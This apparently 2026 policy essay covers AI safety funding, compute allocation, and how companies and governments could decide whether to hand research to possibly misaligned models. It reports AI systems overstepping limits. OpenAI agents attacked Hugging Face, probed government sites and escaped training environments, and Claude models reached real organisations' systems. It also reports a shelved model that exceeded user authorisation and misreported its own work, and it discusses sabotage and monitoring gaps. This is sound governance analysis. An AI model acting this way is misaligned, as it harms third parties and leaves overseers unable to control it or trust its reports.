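For an ordinary Open Philanthropy grant, a fairly junior employee usually found the opportunity and gathered material to persuade a manager, who then had to persuade someone more senior. A grant could pass through as many as four layers of approval. This slow process works when the sums are modest and a month's delay does little harm. But Cotra said nobody would trust a junior employee's judgment about a billion-dollar bet on some kind of research that AI had suddenly become good at. She thought the organisation might need a different process, but didn't know what it would look like.

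Wiblin suggested that whoever ran the fund might also hesitate, because a funder that spent $10 billion on a false alarm would have nothing left for the real crunch time. Cotra agreed, but she worried even more that AI might become excellent at mathematics or technical safety work while staying poor at choosing grants. The funder's staff would then not see in their everyday work how useful AI had become, and there would be too few of them to spend the money well. She would find it easier to act if AI had already taken over much of the organisation's work, because her team of 45 might then have the capacity of 1,000 people.

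A funder can reduce the fear of a false alarm by spending in stages. Under the earlier rule for raising alarms, a response needs less evidence if it would cost less in a false alarm. The board could release a first payment of $500 million well before it would risk $10 billion, if it has agreed on the stages beforehand.

Funders can also write their criteria early. In late 2023 Cotra issued a detailed request for tests of AI agents, which described the properties she wanted and gave good and bad examples. It led to $25 million in grants. The request took a lot of effort for one narrow topic, and she accepted that someone could argue for funding twice as much across ten areas instead. A funder that keeps several such requests in draft would have worked out much of what it wants before crunch time.

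### Computing power

More than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries when Cotra gave her interview. She expects that within a few years AI may do much of the work better than most grant recipients. The money should then mostly go to AI labour, through paid access to a developer's models or rented chips.

She doesn't want funders to wait for crunch time to start. They could repeatedly test which of their grantees' work AI can do, and favour fields where it does well. Open Philanthropy was already paying for many grantees' ChatGPT subscriptions, and she suggested tracking such spending separately to see whether its share of the total was rising on schedule. The share would have to grow by about 70% a year to go from a hypothetical 2% to half in six years.

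Cotra sees two obstacles. A developer with a long lead might keep its best models to itself, as in *AI 2027*. Or it might sell access, but at a price that reflects what it could earn by using the same chips to train its next model. She guesses that the leading companies will be within about a month of each other at the start of crunch time, and that competition will force them to sell. She is much less sure about later in the period. If growth itself speeds up, a company that reaches each stage slightly earlier pulls further ahead and has more reason to keep quiet. Outside funders would therefore do best to buy early in crunch time.

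The price might rise before then. In a May 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Access restrictions are a smaller obstacle. Anthropic's generally available models block prohibited hacking activity, while evaluators and some early partners get versions with weaker safeguards, partly for defensive work. A group that wants to use AI to find security holes before attackers do may need an agreement with Anthropic to use one of these versions, as well as money.

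Cotra suggests that a funder could protect itself against high prices by holding investments that rise with the price of computing power, such as shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. In the extreme case, it could own chips, rent them out in normal times and take them back in crunch time. Suppose the price rises fivefold. A funder holding only cash could buy 20% of the AI labour it had planned. With half its money in shares that tripled, it could buy 40%. With that half in chips instead, the chips would do 50% of the planned work and the remaining cash would buy another 10%, for a total of 60%.

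The hedges are imperfect. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so they could fall while computing power is scarce, for instance if a government restricted what chipmakers may sell. If AI stalls, the funder loses money on its shares, though AI labour would probably be cheap then too. A funder that owns chips also needs models to run on them. Unless a developer agreed to put its latest model on the funder's hardware, the funder would have to use openly available models, which Epoch AI found in May 2026 lagged the best closed models by four months. In the invented history used earlier, software doubles in efficiency about three times in four months once research runs at nearly five times the old pace, so the same lag would be a much bigger disadvantage in crunch time than it is now.

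A funder that owns part of an AI developer is partly hedged, because its money grows as the developer becomes more valuable. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If it did so after the first such rise, the fund would be worth about 2.1 times as much. But the company has mentioned uses such as nonprofit donations and help for workers affected by AI, not safety research, and it hasn't yet decided who will govern the fund.

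### Will developers move their own AI labour?

AI developers will have the most AI labour and the best models. Cotra said that they would probably fail to redirect much of this labour to safety, and pointed out that none had said what fraction they would redirect.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on the alignment of AI smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and press reports said the team had never received anything close to that share.

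Since Cotra's interview, Anthropic has published an estimate of how much of its computing power goes to safety work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how they divide their computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work. The share was about 12% for the part that AI agents were driving. The safety work included alignment, interpretability and testing, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) ("Anthropic proposes three measurements for understanding the pace of development"). Anthropic calls the estimates conservative. It also warns that some safety research depends more on experts than on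 chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

In Cotra's pessimistic example, a company with the equivalent of 100,000 researchers puts 100 of them, or 0.1%, on safety. A 12% share would be 12,000, so Anthropic is well above her bad case if computing power is a fair stand-in for labour. But the figures cover a single week, before crunch time by her definition, and they wouldn't bind the company if a rival were a month behind. They also leave out how staff spend their time, which Cotra wanted to know too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes researchers' time among the measures it recommends that companies track.

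The goals that Anthropic set out in October, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, include dated targets for security, monitoring and policy, but none for the share of computing power or AI labour that goes to safety. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. By 15 January 2027, it plans to publish options for how governments could target the pace of AI development, or explain why it won't. That would leave little time to turn any of the options into rules. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI in September 2026. According to Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, they promised internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessment and a board committee, but did not commit a share of their resources to safety.

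Cotra thought a share for safety research would be hard to set by law or contract. Someone would have to decide what counts as safety research, and auditors would have to ask every team leader what the team was working on, which takes more technical knowledge than regulators have. She also expected that a contract between rivals to reserve, say, half of their computing power would run into problems under competition law.

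In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) try to get around the measurement problem by limiting research that makes AI more capable. Companies would log every job on their chips, with its type, user, model and data, and publish the totals. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%, while customers get 51%. An auditor would still have to decide which research advances capability, but not whether a project really helps safety. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could evade basic logging, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, the error is at least as large as Anthropic's whole safety share.

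A single number can be easier to agree on than a full scheme. In the forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that developers commit a quarter of their computing power to safety by the time a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. The post lists a score of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The 25% figure is based on a loose analogy with nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of a plant's capital cost. ptd acknowledges that 25% is far too little so close to AI that outperforms top experts, but hopes the commitment would set a precedent.

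Cotra proposes raising the safety share on a schedule, because large companies are bad at sudden changes. While computing power is growing, a company can do this without cutting its other research. Suppose it starts with 100 units for research and triples them every year, about the rate that Cunningham and colleagues found for experiments at the leading companies. If the safety share starts at Anthropic's 6% and doubles each year, after three years safety gets 48% of 2,700 units, and other research has still grown from 94 units to 1,404.

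| Year | All research | Safety share | Safety | Other research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6% | 6 | 94 |
| 1 | 300 | 12% | 36 | 264 |
| 2 | 900 | 24% | 216 | 684 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 48% | 1,296 | 1,404 |

Under these steps, the computing power for other research more than doubles every year, so no team has to give up chips it is already using. If the company waited until year 3 and then jumped from 6% to 48%, it would have to cut other research from 2,538 units of computing power to 1,404 in the middle of the race. The safety teams would also have to find a use for eight times as much computing power at once. The steps don't remove the competitive disadvantage, since a rival that stayed at 6% would have 1.8 times as much computing power for capability research by year 3. They also work only while new chips keep arriving. In an intelligence explosion that runs on a fixed stock of chips,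 any increase for safety has to be taken from other uses.

Extra computing power for safety research could come from the customers' share. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. Taking the extra computing power from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but makes customers wait longer for better models. The more customers would gain from the finished technology, the more harm a delay does, so if they would gain a great deal, it is better to give them less computing power in the meantime.

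In the model's baseline, moving customers' computing power to safety early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The accumulated hazard roughly halves in both cases. Gan also tested rules that cut capability research as well, and the best of these did at most one percentage point better. These numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has measured. A developer worried about its rivals might still prefer to take computing power from customers, since it could give up revenue rather than its place in the race.

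Gan also compared committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how well safety research will work with waiting to find out. Committing early did almost as well as waiting, unless the safety work also made the models more capable. Some alignment research probably does, because a model that follows instructions better is also a better research assistant. A company could therefore meet its safety share with work that speeds up the race.

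## Who should decide, and how, when there are only days or weeks?

Extra staff, money and chips let a developer check a new model faster. Somebody still has to decide what to do with the results, perhaps within weeks and on limited evidence.

In a September 2025 essay, the AI Futures Project described a scenario in which the leading American company has trained an AI researcher that outperforms any person, and has only weeks to decide whether to hand its computers over to it. Nobody at the company understands the model well, and it may be misaligned. If the company goes ahead and the model is misaligned, it could sabotage the design of its far more capable successor. But the company may waste America's lead over China and miss out on alignment research if it holds back a model that is aligned.

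The situation comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which a committee of company executives and government officials decides whether to slow down. The scenario has a separate ending for each choice. In the ending where the committee slows down, the company finds that its model is misaligned and shuts it down, according to the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* A real committee can't learn from the story which choice is right, because the writers had already decided that the model was misaligned.

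The AI Futures Project would prefer companies and governments to agree to stop racing. If they won't, it advises companies to plan now how they will decide whether to give a model large amounts of computing power. Each company should work out which risks it is willing to run and what evidence of alignment it would need first, and revise the answers as it learns more. The project expects companies to plan more fairly while they don't yet know which policy will suit them. It also fears that a company that waits will be too rushed to consult the public or Congress, and too locked down for outside experts to help.

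It would also keep the decision from resting only with the chief executive and shareholders, who will have a strong financial reason not to pause once the company's value is soaring. At a minimum, the company would have to consult a named safety officer before any risky deployment. This is a weak safeguard, since the chief executive could still overrule the officer. The project would prefer "three lines of defence", an arrangement common in banking in which the people doing the work manage its risks, a separate risk team checks them, and internal auditors check both.

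### Working the choice with numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model has a 5% chance of being misaligned, and that handing the research to a misaligned model would do 100 units of harm. The company could first spend four weeks on more tests, but the delay would do 2 units of harm through lost lead and lost research. If the tests would catch 60% of misaligned models, they would prevent 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 units of expected harm, more than the delay would cause, so the company should wait. If they would catch only 30%, they would prevent 1.5 units, so the company should go ahead.

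In general, waiting is worth it when

p × d × H > C

where p is the chance that the model is misaligned, d the share of misaligned models that the test catches, H the harm and C the cost of the delay. With H at 100 and C at 2, the test has to be at least this good:

| Chance that the model is misaligned | Share of misaligned models the test must catch |
|---|---|
| 1% | No test is good enough |
| 2% | 100% |
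| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% |

Two careful people who agree on everything else could still reach opposite answers if one puts the chance at 2% and the other at 20%.

The other inputs matter as much. Cotra guesses that the leading companies will be about a month apart when crunch time starts, so a four-week delay could use up a company's whole lead. If the delay then means a loss of 6 units instead of 2, even a perfect test isn't worth waiting for at a 5% chance of misalignment. False alarms also make testing less worthwhile. Suppose the test that catches 60% of misaligned models also flags 10% of sound ones, and that replacing a flagged model means a loss of 10 units. The company would replace a model 12.5% of the time, for an average loss of 1.25 units. That reduces the benefit of testing from 3 units to 1.75, which is less than the 2 units lost by waiting, so the company should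 go ahead without the test.

The formula also shows when to stop testing. If the model passes a test that catches 60% of misaligned models and never raises false alarms, the chance that it is misaligned falls from 5% to about 2%. A second, unrelated test of the same quality would prevent only about 1.2 units of harm, so it wouldn't justify another four weeks.

It also matters who does this calculation, because most of the harm from a misaligned AI would fall on people outside the company. If shareholders count only 10 of the 100 units as their own loss but bear the full loss from the delay, then at a 5% chance of misalignment a perfect test saves them half a unit, while the delay loses them 2. They would go ahead without any test, having correctly calculated that this was better for them.

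A company can prepare each input to the decision differently. It can measure a test's detection rate in advance on models with planted faults. How long a delay is justified to prevent a given amount of harm to other people is a question of values, which the company needs to discuss with people outside it. The estimated chance of misalignment will change as results come in, but staff can agree beforehand how far a given result should move it. If they leave all this until the model exists, anyone who already wants to go ahead or to stop can find plausible inputs that support that choice.

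### Handing over without deciding to

The choice to hand over to AIs may never come up as a single question on a set date. *Types of handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they put an AI in a position to do them serious harm if it chose to. They hand over decisions when the AI decides, or when a person still signs off but in practice accepts whatever the AI recommends.

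People already hand work over to AI on a small scale. A programmer who has an AI write most of a program is trusting it not to hide security holes that the programmer would miss. A company could make thousands of such handovers, each of them sensible, and end up depending on a model's good behavior without anyone having decided that it should. A useful rule would therefore list the steps that count as a handover, such as letting a model change its own monitoring or start large training runs without approval.

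The AI Futures Project generally expects leaders to trust AI systems too early and let them make decisions too late, though it isn't confident of this. For a while, AI systems might be able to take over even though people were still delaying their useful work by insisting on approving everything. One reader of the draft asked whether a president who makes every decision based on an AI's briefings is still in control. The same question applies to the people judging a new model. In *AI 2027*, the suspect model advises the company's leaders on strategy and helps run its network security, so some of their evidence about the model comes from the model itself. A company could forbid this in advance and have people, or an older and weaker model, prepare the evidence instead.

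Another reader thought it might well be right to give up control while there was still a serious chance that the AI systems were scheming, because the alternatives could be worse. The draft allows for this too, for example if an arms race is close to becoming a world war. In the formula, these people are arguing about how much harm delay would do. Someone who expects a rival to build a worse AI during the delay, or a war to start, puts that harm far above 2 units.

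### What pressure does to judgement

In 1981 the organisational researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued that individuals, groups and organisations all respond to threats by taking in less information, falling back on habits they know well, and concentrating control in fewer hands. They called this threat rigidity and based the idea on earlier research, including studies of people under stress and groups in crisis. They thought the response could help against a familiar threat, because the practised reaction is then probably right, but that it tends to do harm in a new situation.

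AI companies are most practised at building and releasing models quickly. If a rival catches up, threat rigidity would lead a handful of executives to do more of the same and listen to fewer objections. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed in the 1970s, implies that people facing a loss will take larger gambles to avoid it rather than fall back on routine. In this case the two theories predict much the same thing, because habit and fear of losing the race both favour going ahead.

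Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting mistakes in expert judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the situation contains reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighting and chess largely meet these conditions, but picking shares and forecasting politics years ahead don't. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is correct.

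Nobody has yet handed a company's research to an AI that outperforms every human researcher, so nobody has learned from repeated experience how such handovers turn out. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, neither an executive's strong sense that the model is fine nor a safety researcher's strong sense that it isn't deserves much weight. Some smaller judgements do meet the conditions. For example, an engineer who has investigated hundreds of odd training logs has usually found out within hours which ones came from bugs. A company could therefore let experienced engineers stop a run on a hunch, since a stop of a few hours does little harm, and reserve its written criteria and formal reviews for the handover.

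Kahneman and Klein also both favoured the premortem, an exercise Klein devised. Before committing to a plan, the team imagines that the plan has failed badly, and each person takes a couple of minutes to write down why. People who would hesitate to criticise the boss's plan find it easier to explain a failure that everyone has agreed to imagine. The premortem is one of the few techniques a team can still use when it has only an afternoon.

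### Procedures and how they fail

With a **fixed trigger**, a company agrees beforehand that a given result will lead to a given action. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), for example, proposes risk thresholds beyond which development must halt. Staff would also have to report to leaders at regular intervals, whenever training passed set amounts of computing power, and when anyone detected a worrying ability. A trigger keeps a decision from depending on people's mood at the time, but it works only for dangers that somebody foresaw and can measure, so a model can stay below every threshold and still be dangerous. The people bound by a threshold can also rewrite it, and they will be most tempted to do so when a model is about to cross it.

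A **default action** settles what happens if nobody decides in time. For example, under a rule OpenAI adopted in August 2026, a flagged process stops unless someone clears the alert within 30 minutes. A company without a written rule still has a default, because its computers keep running until somebody stops them. A committee that can't agree has then in effect voted to continue. If most alerts are harmless, a default to stop can teach staff to clear them by reflex, leaving a record of approvals that nobody thought about. On a decision that takes weeks, it also lets a minority who want to stop get their way by dragging out the discussion.

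An **independent veto** gives someone the right to say no. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, both technical staff and leaders can start an emergency pause. Adding veto holders makes it more likely that someone stops a bad run, but also that someone stops a good one. If five people judge independently, and each catches 60% of bad runs and wrongly blocks 5% of sound ones, together they catch 99% of bad runs and block 23% of sound ones. If all five read the same summary and think alike, they do little better than one person. OpenAI's veto holders are probably closer to this second case, because they are all senior leaders of the same company. A veto's independence also depends on its holder's job. The European Union's code of practice requires AI companies to give named people responsibility for severe risks, with some independence, but the AI Futures Project expects regulators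 to have trouble telling from outside whether companies follow the spirit of this requirement.

**Assigned dissent** means requiring someone to argue against the plan, as OpenAI's rules for training runs do. The danger is that everyone treats it as a formality. In experiments that the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published in 2001, groups thought less originally when someone played devil's advocate than when someone really disagreed. A company would do better to pick a dissenter who already has doubts than to assign the role by rota. It also helps if the dissenter's promotion doesn't depend on the people running the project.

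**Outside review** brings in people with no stake in the model. It is the slowest of the five to arrange, and outsiders often depend on the company for access, information and sometimes money. The AI Futures Project thinks a company could tighten its security so much during crunch time that outsiders can no longer work there. It suggests the company might then hire staff from organisations such as METR or Apollo Research, who would bring their skills but no longer be independent.

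The procedures can make up for one another's weaknesses if a company sets their order beforehand. For a four-week decision, the default could be not to give the model the computers. Outside testers and the dissenter would start on the first day, the team would compare results with its criteria after three weeks, and the veto holders would have the last few days to decide. If any of them hadn't signed by day 28, the model would stay switched off until they had. A company that feared being blocked forever could let the board overrule a missing signature in writing, so there would at least be a record of who chose to go ahead.

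### How real decisions went

The best-known attempt by a board to overrule an AI company's leadership was at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, after some weeks of private discussion, four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Their evidence included a 52-page memo by one of the four, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who later testified that much of the material came from another executive. They told Microsoft, the largest investor, only minutes before the announcement. Helen Toner, another of the four, later explained that they had expected Altman to do all he could to stop them if he found out. After the dismissal, almost all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

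On paper, OpenAI's board was close to what the AI Futures Project recommends. It controlled the company through a nonprofit, and three of the four directors who dismissed Altman were independent and held no shares. But the fourth, Sutskever, had a financial stake, as did other employees, and staff were expecting to sell some of their holdings at a valuation reported to be about $86 billion. Microsoft could offer them salaries and computers. The law firm WilmerHale later concluded that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. It found that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concern about safety or the pace of development, and had done so in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. The case is therefore poor evidence about how a safety veto would work, but better evidence that a board's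 veto has little effect if the people who must carry it out can quit together. A board that wants the right to stop a training run needs staff and investors to accept that right long before the board uses it.

Anthropic made a much less dramatic decision in July 2026, when it halted outside evaluators' tests of its models' hacking ability because Claude models had reached the systems of real organisations during misconfigured tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, as it described in its August post on alignment and security. The evidence was unusually clear, since the breaches had already happened. But according to Anadolu Agency's report of the disclosure, the faulty tests dated back to April, so it took about three months to find the problem. Outside hacking tests are also one of the ways a company learns how dangerous its model is, so while they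 were suspended, Anthropic had less evidence for its other decisions.

OpenAI paused work twice that summer and autumn. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week stop to reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The second pause was the 11-day halt after a model got online during training on 20 September. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The 30-minute rule would have stopped it roughly two hours sooner, if the rule covered that run and nobody had cleared the alert.

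Outsiders learned of the pause late and in pieces. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. According to OpenAI's account in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training restarted on 1 October. An 11-day pause must then have begun on 20 September, the day of the escape, so the public learned of the decision about five days after OpenAI made it.

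The restart is the more revealing decision. OpenAI had told Condon's news agency that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Outsiders can't use that standard to check whether it resumed too early. To test its defences, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and reported that it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is good evidence that it fixed specific weaknesses, but it doesn't rule out harder routes, and OpenAI designed the test itself while wanting to restart.

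OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, had published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders had therefore reviewed OpenAI's systems, but its decision to resume did not depend on their approval.

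OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said this was because the model sometimes exceeded what users had authorised without asking and didn't always report accurately what it had done. It scored worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the company didn't name (The Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Jain also said that training a model to persist with hard tasks made it more likely to overstep, so the fault was partly a side effect of something customers want.

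OpenAI gave up a launch that was weeks away over evidence that, by its own account, showed a shortfall rather than a disaster. This suggests that its internal bar had some influence on the decision, but without the names of the tests or the pass marks, outsiders can't tell whether the company set that bar beforehand. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, also reported Jain's remark that the company keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. The AI Futures Project is worried about the decision on a model that the company would use itself, where no customers are waiting and a lower bar might apply.

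Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit but argued that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. In every case since July 2026, the developer found the evidence, judged it, and chose when to tell people. The usual reply, that nobody else knows enough to decide within days, is largely true at present, partly because developers share so little before they decide.

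### The White House accord

The American government has so far left these decisions to the companies. On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI's announcement, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The one-page accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

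Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight that the companies promised. The company's controls cover its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and are meant to keep the models from breaking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed. A board committee, which must be independent, receives reports from that team and from an outside auditor or evaluator, and makes sure the company acts on them. Each company picks its own auditor, and the accord sets no common method of testing.

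These layers resemble the AI Futures Project's three lines of defence with a board committee on top. They mostly show whether controls are working, which is useful because in several of the cases above the company learned of the problem late. But knowing that a control has failed doesn't settle whether to stop a run, who can order a stop, or what happens if the committee and the chief executive disagree.

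The signatories agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, when each company "will aim to" have had its board committee meet to review compliance. That would be four months after the signing, whereas the whole decision takes weeks in the AI Futures Project's example.

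The accord may come to matter more than its wording suggests. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed. A court or an insurer might then ask why a developer had no outside auditor. The government is also building some capacity. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, was created on 4 October and is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the beginning of February. But Trump has ruled out "putting on brakes", so a company that wants someone else to make it stop can't count on Washington to do so.

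For now, the board committees are the closest the accord has to decision-makers who don't profit from going ahead, and they could use their January meetings to settle practical matters before anything urgent comes up. A committee that might have to rule on a handover within weeks would need the right to meet at a day's notice, direct access to the auditor, its own agreed figures for harm and delay, and a written power to refuse. Staff and investors would also need to know about that power. OpenAI's directors had such a power on paper in 2023 but couldn't enforce it.

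## What laws and orders can be drafted before a crisis?

A company's board needs only one meeting to give a committee the power to refuse. A government usually needs a law to do the same, and legislatures rarely write a good one in a few weeks. But officials can draft the law beforehand, even if nobody would vote for it yet.

The political scientist John Kingdon explained why drafting proposals before a crisis can be worthwhile in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which he based on interviews with people in and around the American government. He described three streams that run mostly independently: problems that catch officials' attention, proposals that specialists have been refining for years, and politics, meaning elections and the public mood. Large changes become likely when all three come together in what he called a policy window. Windows close quickly, because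 attention moves on or officials feel they have dealt with the problem. Officials have little time to develop a solution while a window is open, so they mostly choose among existing proposals.

### The bank rescue of 2008

In March 2008, the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed. Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, two officials at the US Treasury, then wrote a plan for a worse crisis, dated 15 April and titled "'Break the Glass' Bank Recapitalization Plan". Under the plan, Congress would let the Treasury buy up to $500 billion of mortgage-related assets from banks at prices set by auction. The plan also listed alternatives, including buying shares in the banks. The Treasury kept the plan to itself because its officials believed that Congress wouldn't act until a crisis forced it to.

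Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. Three days later the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve asked congressional leaders for help, and on 20 September the Treasury sent them a three-page bill. It would have authorized $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets and barred courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions. Congress wrote a much longer version, which the House voted down on 29 September. A revised version became law on 3 October, 15 days after the first request.

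The Treasury hardly used the law as planned. On 14 October it announced that it would put up to $250 billion into bank shares, and two weeks later it bought the first $115 billion. In November Paulson dropped the plan to buy mortgage assets. Pricing thousands of different securities would have taken too long while markets were falling, and Britain had already announced that it would buy shares in its banks. Buying shares also supported more lending per dollar. If a bank needs $1 of its own capital for every $10 it lends, a dollar spent on new shares supports $10 of lending, while a dollar spent on its mortgage assets at a fair price frees only ten cents of capital, which supports $1 of lending.

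The memo probably saved time, because the Treasury could name a plan and an amount within days and had already considered buying bank shares, the alternative it ended up using. Nobody can say how much time, since there is no similar crisis without a memo to compare it with. But the memo's preferred tool was the wrong one, and the three-page bill would have made the mistake hard to correct because it covered only mortgage-related assets, not bank shares. The Treasury could switch because the final law also let it buy any other financial instrument that the secretary, after consulting the Federal Reserve chairman, thought necessary for financial stability.

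Congress also added safeguards the Treasury hadn't asked for. It released the money in stages and created a special inspector general and an oversight panel. The power to make new purchases ended in October 2010, the latest date the law allowed.

### The PATRIOT Act

The USA PATRIOT Act shows what can go wrong when the texts are ready and few people read them. About a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Justice Department sent Congress a set of proposals. Congress had declined to grant some of them in full in the 1990s, such as wider use of wiretaps that follow a person instead of a particular phone. A House committee unanimously approved a narrower bill, but the House's leaders replaced it overnight with a text closer to the Senate's. The final bill passed the House by 357 to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1, and President Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks.

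Section 215 of the Patriot Act let investigators obtain business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry. The government later relied on it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this only in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section had never authorised the bulk collection. Congress had given Section 215 an expiry date, but kept extending that date.

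Both laws drew on prepared material and passed within weeks. The bank rescue had better safeguards partly because congressional leaders wouldn't accept the Treasury's three-page bill as it stood and negotiated safeguards into it before the first House vote. Public attention also helped, since voters knew what the $700 billion was for, while a change in the rules on business records was much harder to notice.

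### Drafts for an AI emergency

An AI law written for crunch time has to specify at least what triggers the power, which official decides, what that official may order, how a company can challenge the order, and when it expires. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd recommends planning emergency responses in advance, including an off-switch, and working out now how an international slowdown would operate, so that it is ready when there is political will for it. A slowdown would need ways to verify that everyone is observing it, and those would take more than a week to develop.

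Two U.S. House of Representatives bills come closest to this. Their sponsors introduced both on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsor *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran sponsor the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
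|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A listed incident that has already happened, outside testing |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Powers | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or use inside the company | Cut off some or all users, or shut the model down |
| Challenge | Ruling within 30 days of a request; courts can review final orders | Ruling within 5 days of a request, or it fails; courts can review orders |
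| Expiry | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, which is renewable | None |
| Largest fine for defying an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must do so by helping someone make a weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The secretary can issue a provisional order before the technical assessment is ready, and without warning the company if the danger is too close to allow it. Apart from constitutional claims, nobody can challenge the order in court until the secretary makes it final. The secretary has 45 days to issue a final order, but the company has ten days to ask for a hearing and the secretary has 30 days to rule,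 which can leave only five days.

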